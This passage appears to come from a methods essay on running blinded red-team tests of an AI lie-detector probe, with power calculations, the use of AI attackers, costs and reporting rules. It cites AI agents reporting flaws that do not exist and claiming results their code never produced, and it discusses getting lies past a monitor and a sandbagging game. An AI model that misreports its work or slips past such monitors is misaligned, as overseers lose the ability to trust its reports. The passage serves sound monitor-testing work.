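| **Not told the mechanism** | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| **Told the mechanism** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Mechanism knowledge raised the share from 30% to 70% for teams without the builder's expectations, and from 25% to 55% for teams with them. The average effect is

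$$\frac{(70-30)+(55-25)}{2} = +35 \text{ points}.$$

The average effect of the expectations is

$$\frac{(25-30)+(55-70)}{2} = -10 \text{ points}.$$

These figures seem to support both telling the attacker about the mechanism and withholding the expectations, but the support for the first is stronger. If every confound counts as an independent trial, each average has a margin of error of about 20 points. The effect of knowing the mechanism is clearly above zero even with that margin, but the effect of knowing the expectations could be zero or even positive.

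The most important comparison for a builder who has already decided to disclose the mechanism is between 14 finds and 11. The difference is 15 points, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{20}} \approx 0.30,$$

or 30 points. So the expectations might have cost the team 45 points or helped it by 15.

A larger experiment would settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the number of trials in each arm (each group that gets the same information) would have to be about

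$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.15^2} \approx 160.$$

That is eight teams in each arm, with 20 confounds per team. Even this is probably too few, because a skilled team will do well on most of its 20, so finds by the same team probably aren't independent. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per team and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 20$ and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each arm needs 464 trials, or 24 teams. With only one team in each arm, as in the table, nobody could tell whether the expectations or a difference in skill had caused the gap.

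The result would also depend on which expectations the teams received, because assurances that were all true might save time, while mostly false ones would do more harm. The experimenters should use statements that real builders make, and report how many were false for the planted confounds. They should also include some versions of the probe with no planted confound, as Taylor and colleagues included harmless models. Otherwise a team could score well by claiming that every probe has every confound the team can think of.

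### AI attackers

Blinding is much cheaper with an AI attacker because a custodian doesn't have to hire anyone new. A new copy of a language model with an empty context retains nothing from earlier sessions, so the custodian can give one copy the builder's list and another copy the same files without it. Several hundred trials per arm would be very expensive with human teams but may be affordable with AI ones.

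Copies of the same model are likely to have the same blind spots, though, so a thousand runs may provide much less information than a thousand independent attackers. Using several models would help. The results would also apply only to AI attackers, and human red teams might respond differently to assurances.

Even with an empty context, the model may know what the builder expects. It may have read the builder's paper during training, or may find it if it can search the web. It may also infer from the brief which answer the builder wants, especially if the brief asks it to "confirm that the probe is robust". Even the neutral brief above implies that there are flaws to find, and AI agents looking for flaws sometimes report ones that don't exist. The custodian can run the test with several versions of the brief and see whether the results change. The custodian can also use the guessing check,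 which takes almost no effort if other copies of the model do the guessing.

An AI attacker's reports may also be wrong. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 research problems based on published papers. Some of the agents' reports claimed results that their code had not produced, or described methods that the logs showed they had never run. The study is also a practical example of separating what a searcher may see from what it may not. The researchers showed the agents only each paper's background and unsolved problem and withheld its findings, although they also withheld its methods.

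An AI attacker that reports 60 failed attempts may therefore have made fewer, or made them badly, so someone has to compare the report with the logs. Fei and colleagues tested two AI judges on 50 of the research attempts and measured their agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that read only the transcript scored 0.53, and the one that could examine all the files and run the code scored 0.75. The second judge also had more detailed instructions, so the extra access may not account for the whole difference.

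This creates a problem for blind judging, because the logs show who made each claim. The custodian can have one person, or an AI agent, read the full logs and confirm that each reported attempt took place. The blind judge then sees only the answers and the evidence for each confound.

### The costs

A staged test takes longer than an ordinary one. The investigators in the sandbagging game had 280 person-hours, including the trial. That total excludes the time they spent preparing their methods and the work of the other team and the referee. The test of the lie detector also needs a custodian and a judge.

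Withholding the expectations will waste some of the attackers' time. If the builder already knows that the probe flags sarcasm, the attackers may spend days rediscovering this in their first search. The builder can reduce the waste by fixing known weaknesses before the test. It should not leave a serious flaw in a deployed monitor just to keep the attackers blind.

Leaks are likely in a test that lasts for weeks, because attackers will have questions about the code and the builder is best able to answer them. The questions should go through the custodian in writing, to keep a record and give every team the same answers. If an attacker learns what the builder expects, the result is still usable as long as the leak is reported. For that reason, the sandbagging game's duty to disclose is worth copying.

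A small project may not have the resources for this. A builder can still get much of the benefit by writing down its predictions before the test, having a colleague remove opinions from the files, and withholding its list until the attackers have filed a first report.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model and a description of every attack and its settings. They also want detectors to come with a curve that shows how the error rates change with the threshold. A report on a staged test should add:

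- which parts of the detector the attackers saw, and whether they received scores, flags or nothing after each attempt
- which of the builder's expectations they knew, when they learned them and how
- how many people or models took part, how long they had, how many attempts they made and how varied those were
- the results of the first search, separately from anything found after the list was opened
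- the sealed document and the proof of its date
- every round of attack and repair, with the version of the detector in each
- what the judge knew.

A public report on a monitor already in use can leave out the attacks, and the custodian can give them to the builder privately. The success rates and a description of what the attackers knew are enough for most readers.

For the lie detector, the main result might read: "Three attackers had the weights, threshold, training data and exact scores for version 2 of the probe. In two weeks they got 22 of 100 lies past it. They had not seen our predictions, but one had read our paper. After another week with our list of suspected weaknesses, they got 30 past it." Someone deciding whether to rely on the probe can learn more from this than from a statement that it "withstood red-teaming".

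Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. A builder could likewise seal its predictions, clean its files and appoint a blind judge, but hire attackers who aren't good enough to find anything. The builder would discover this if it had them look for a few planted confounds before the main test.
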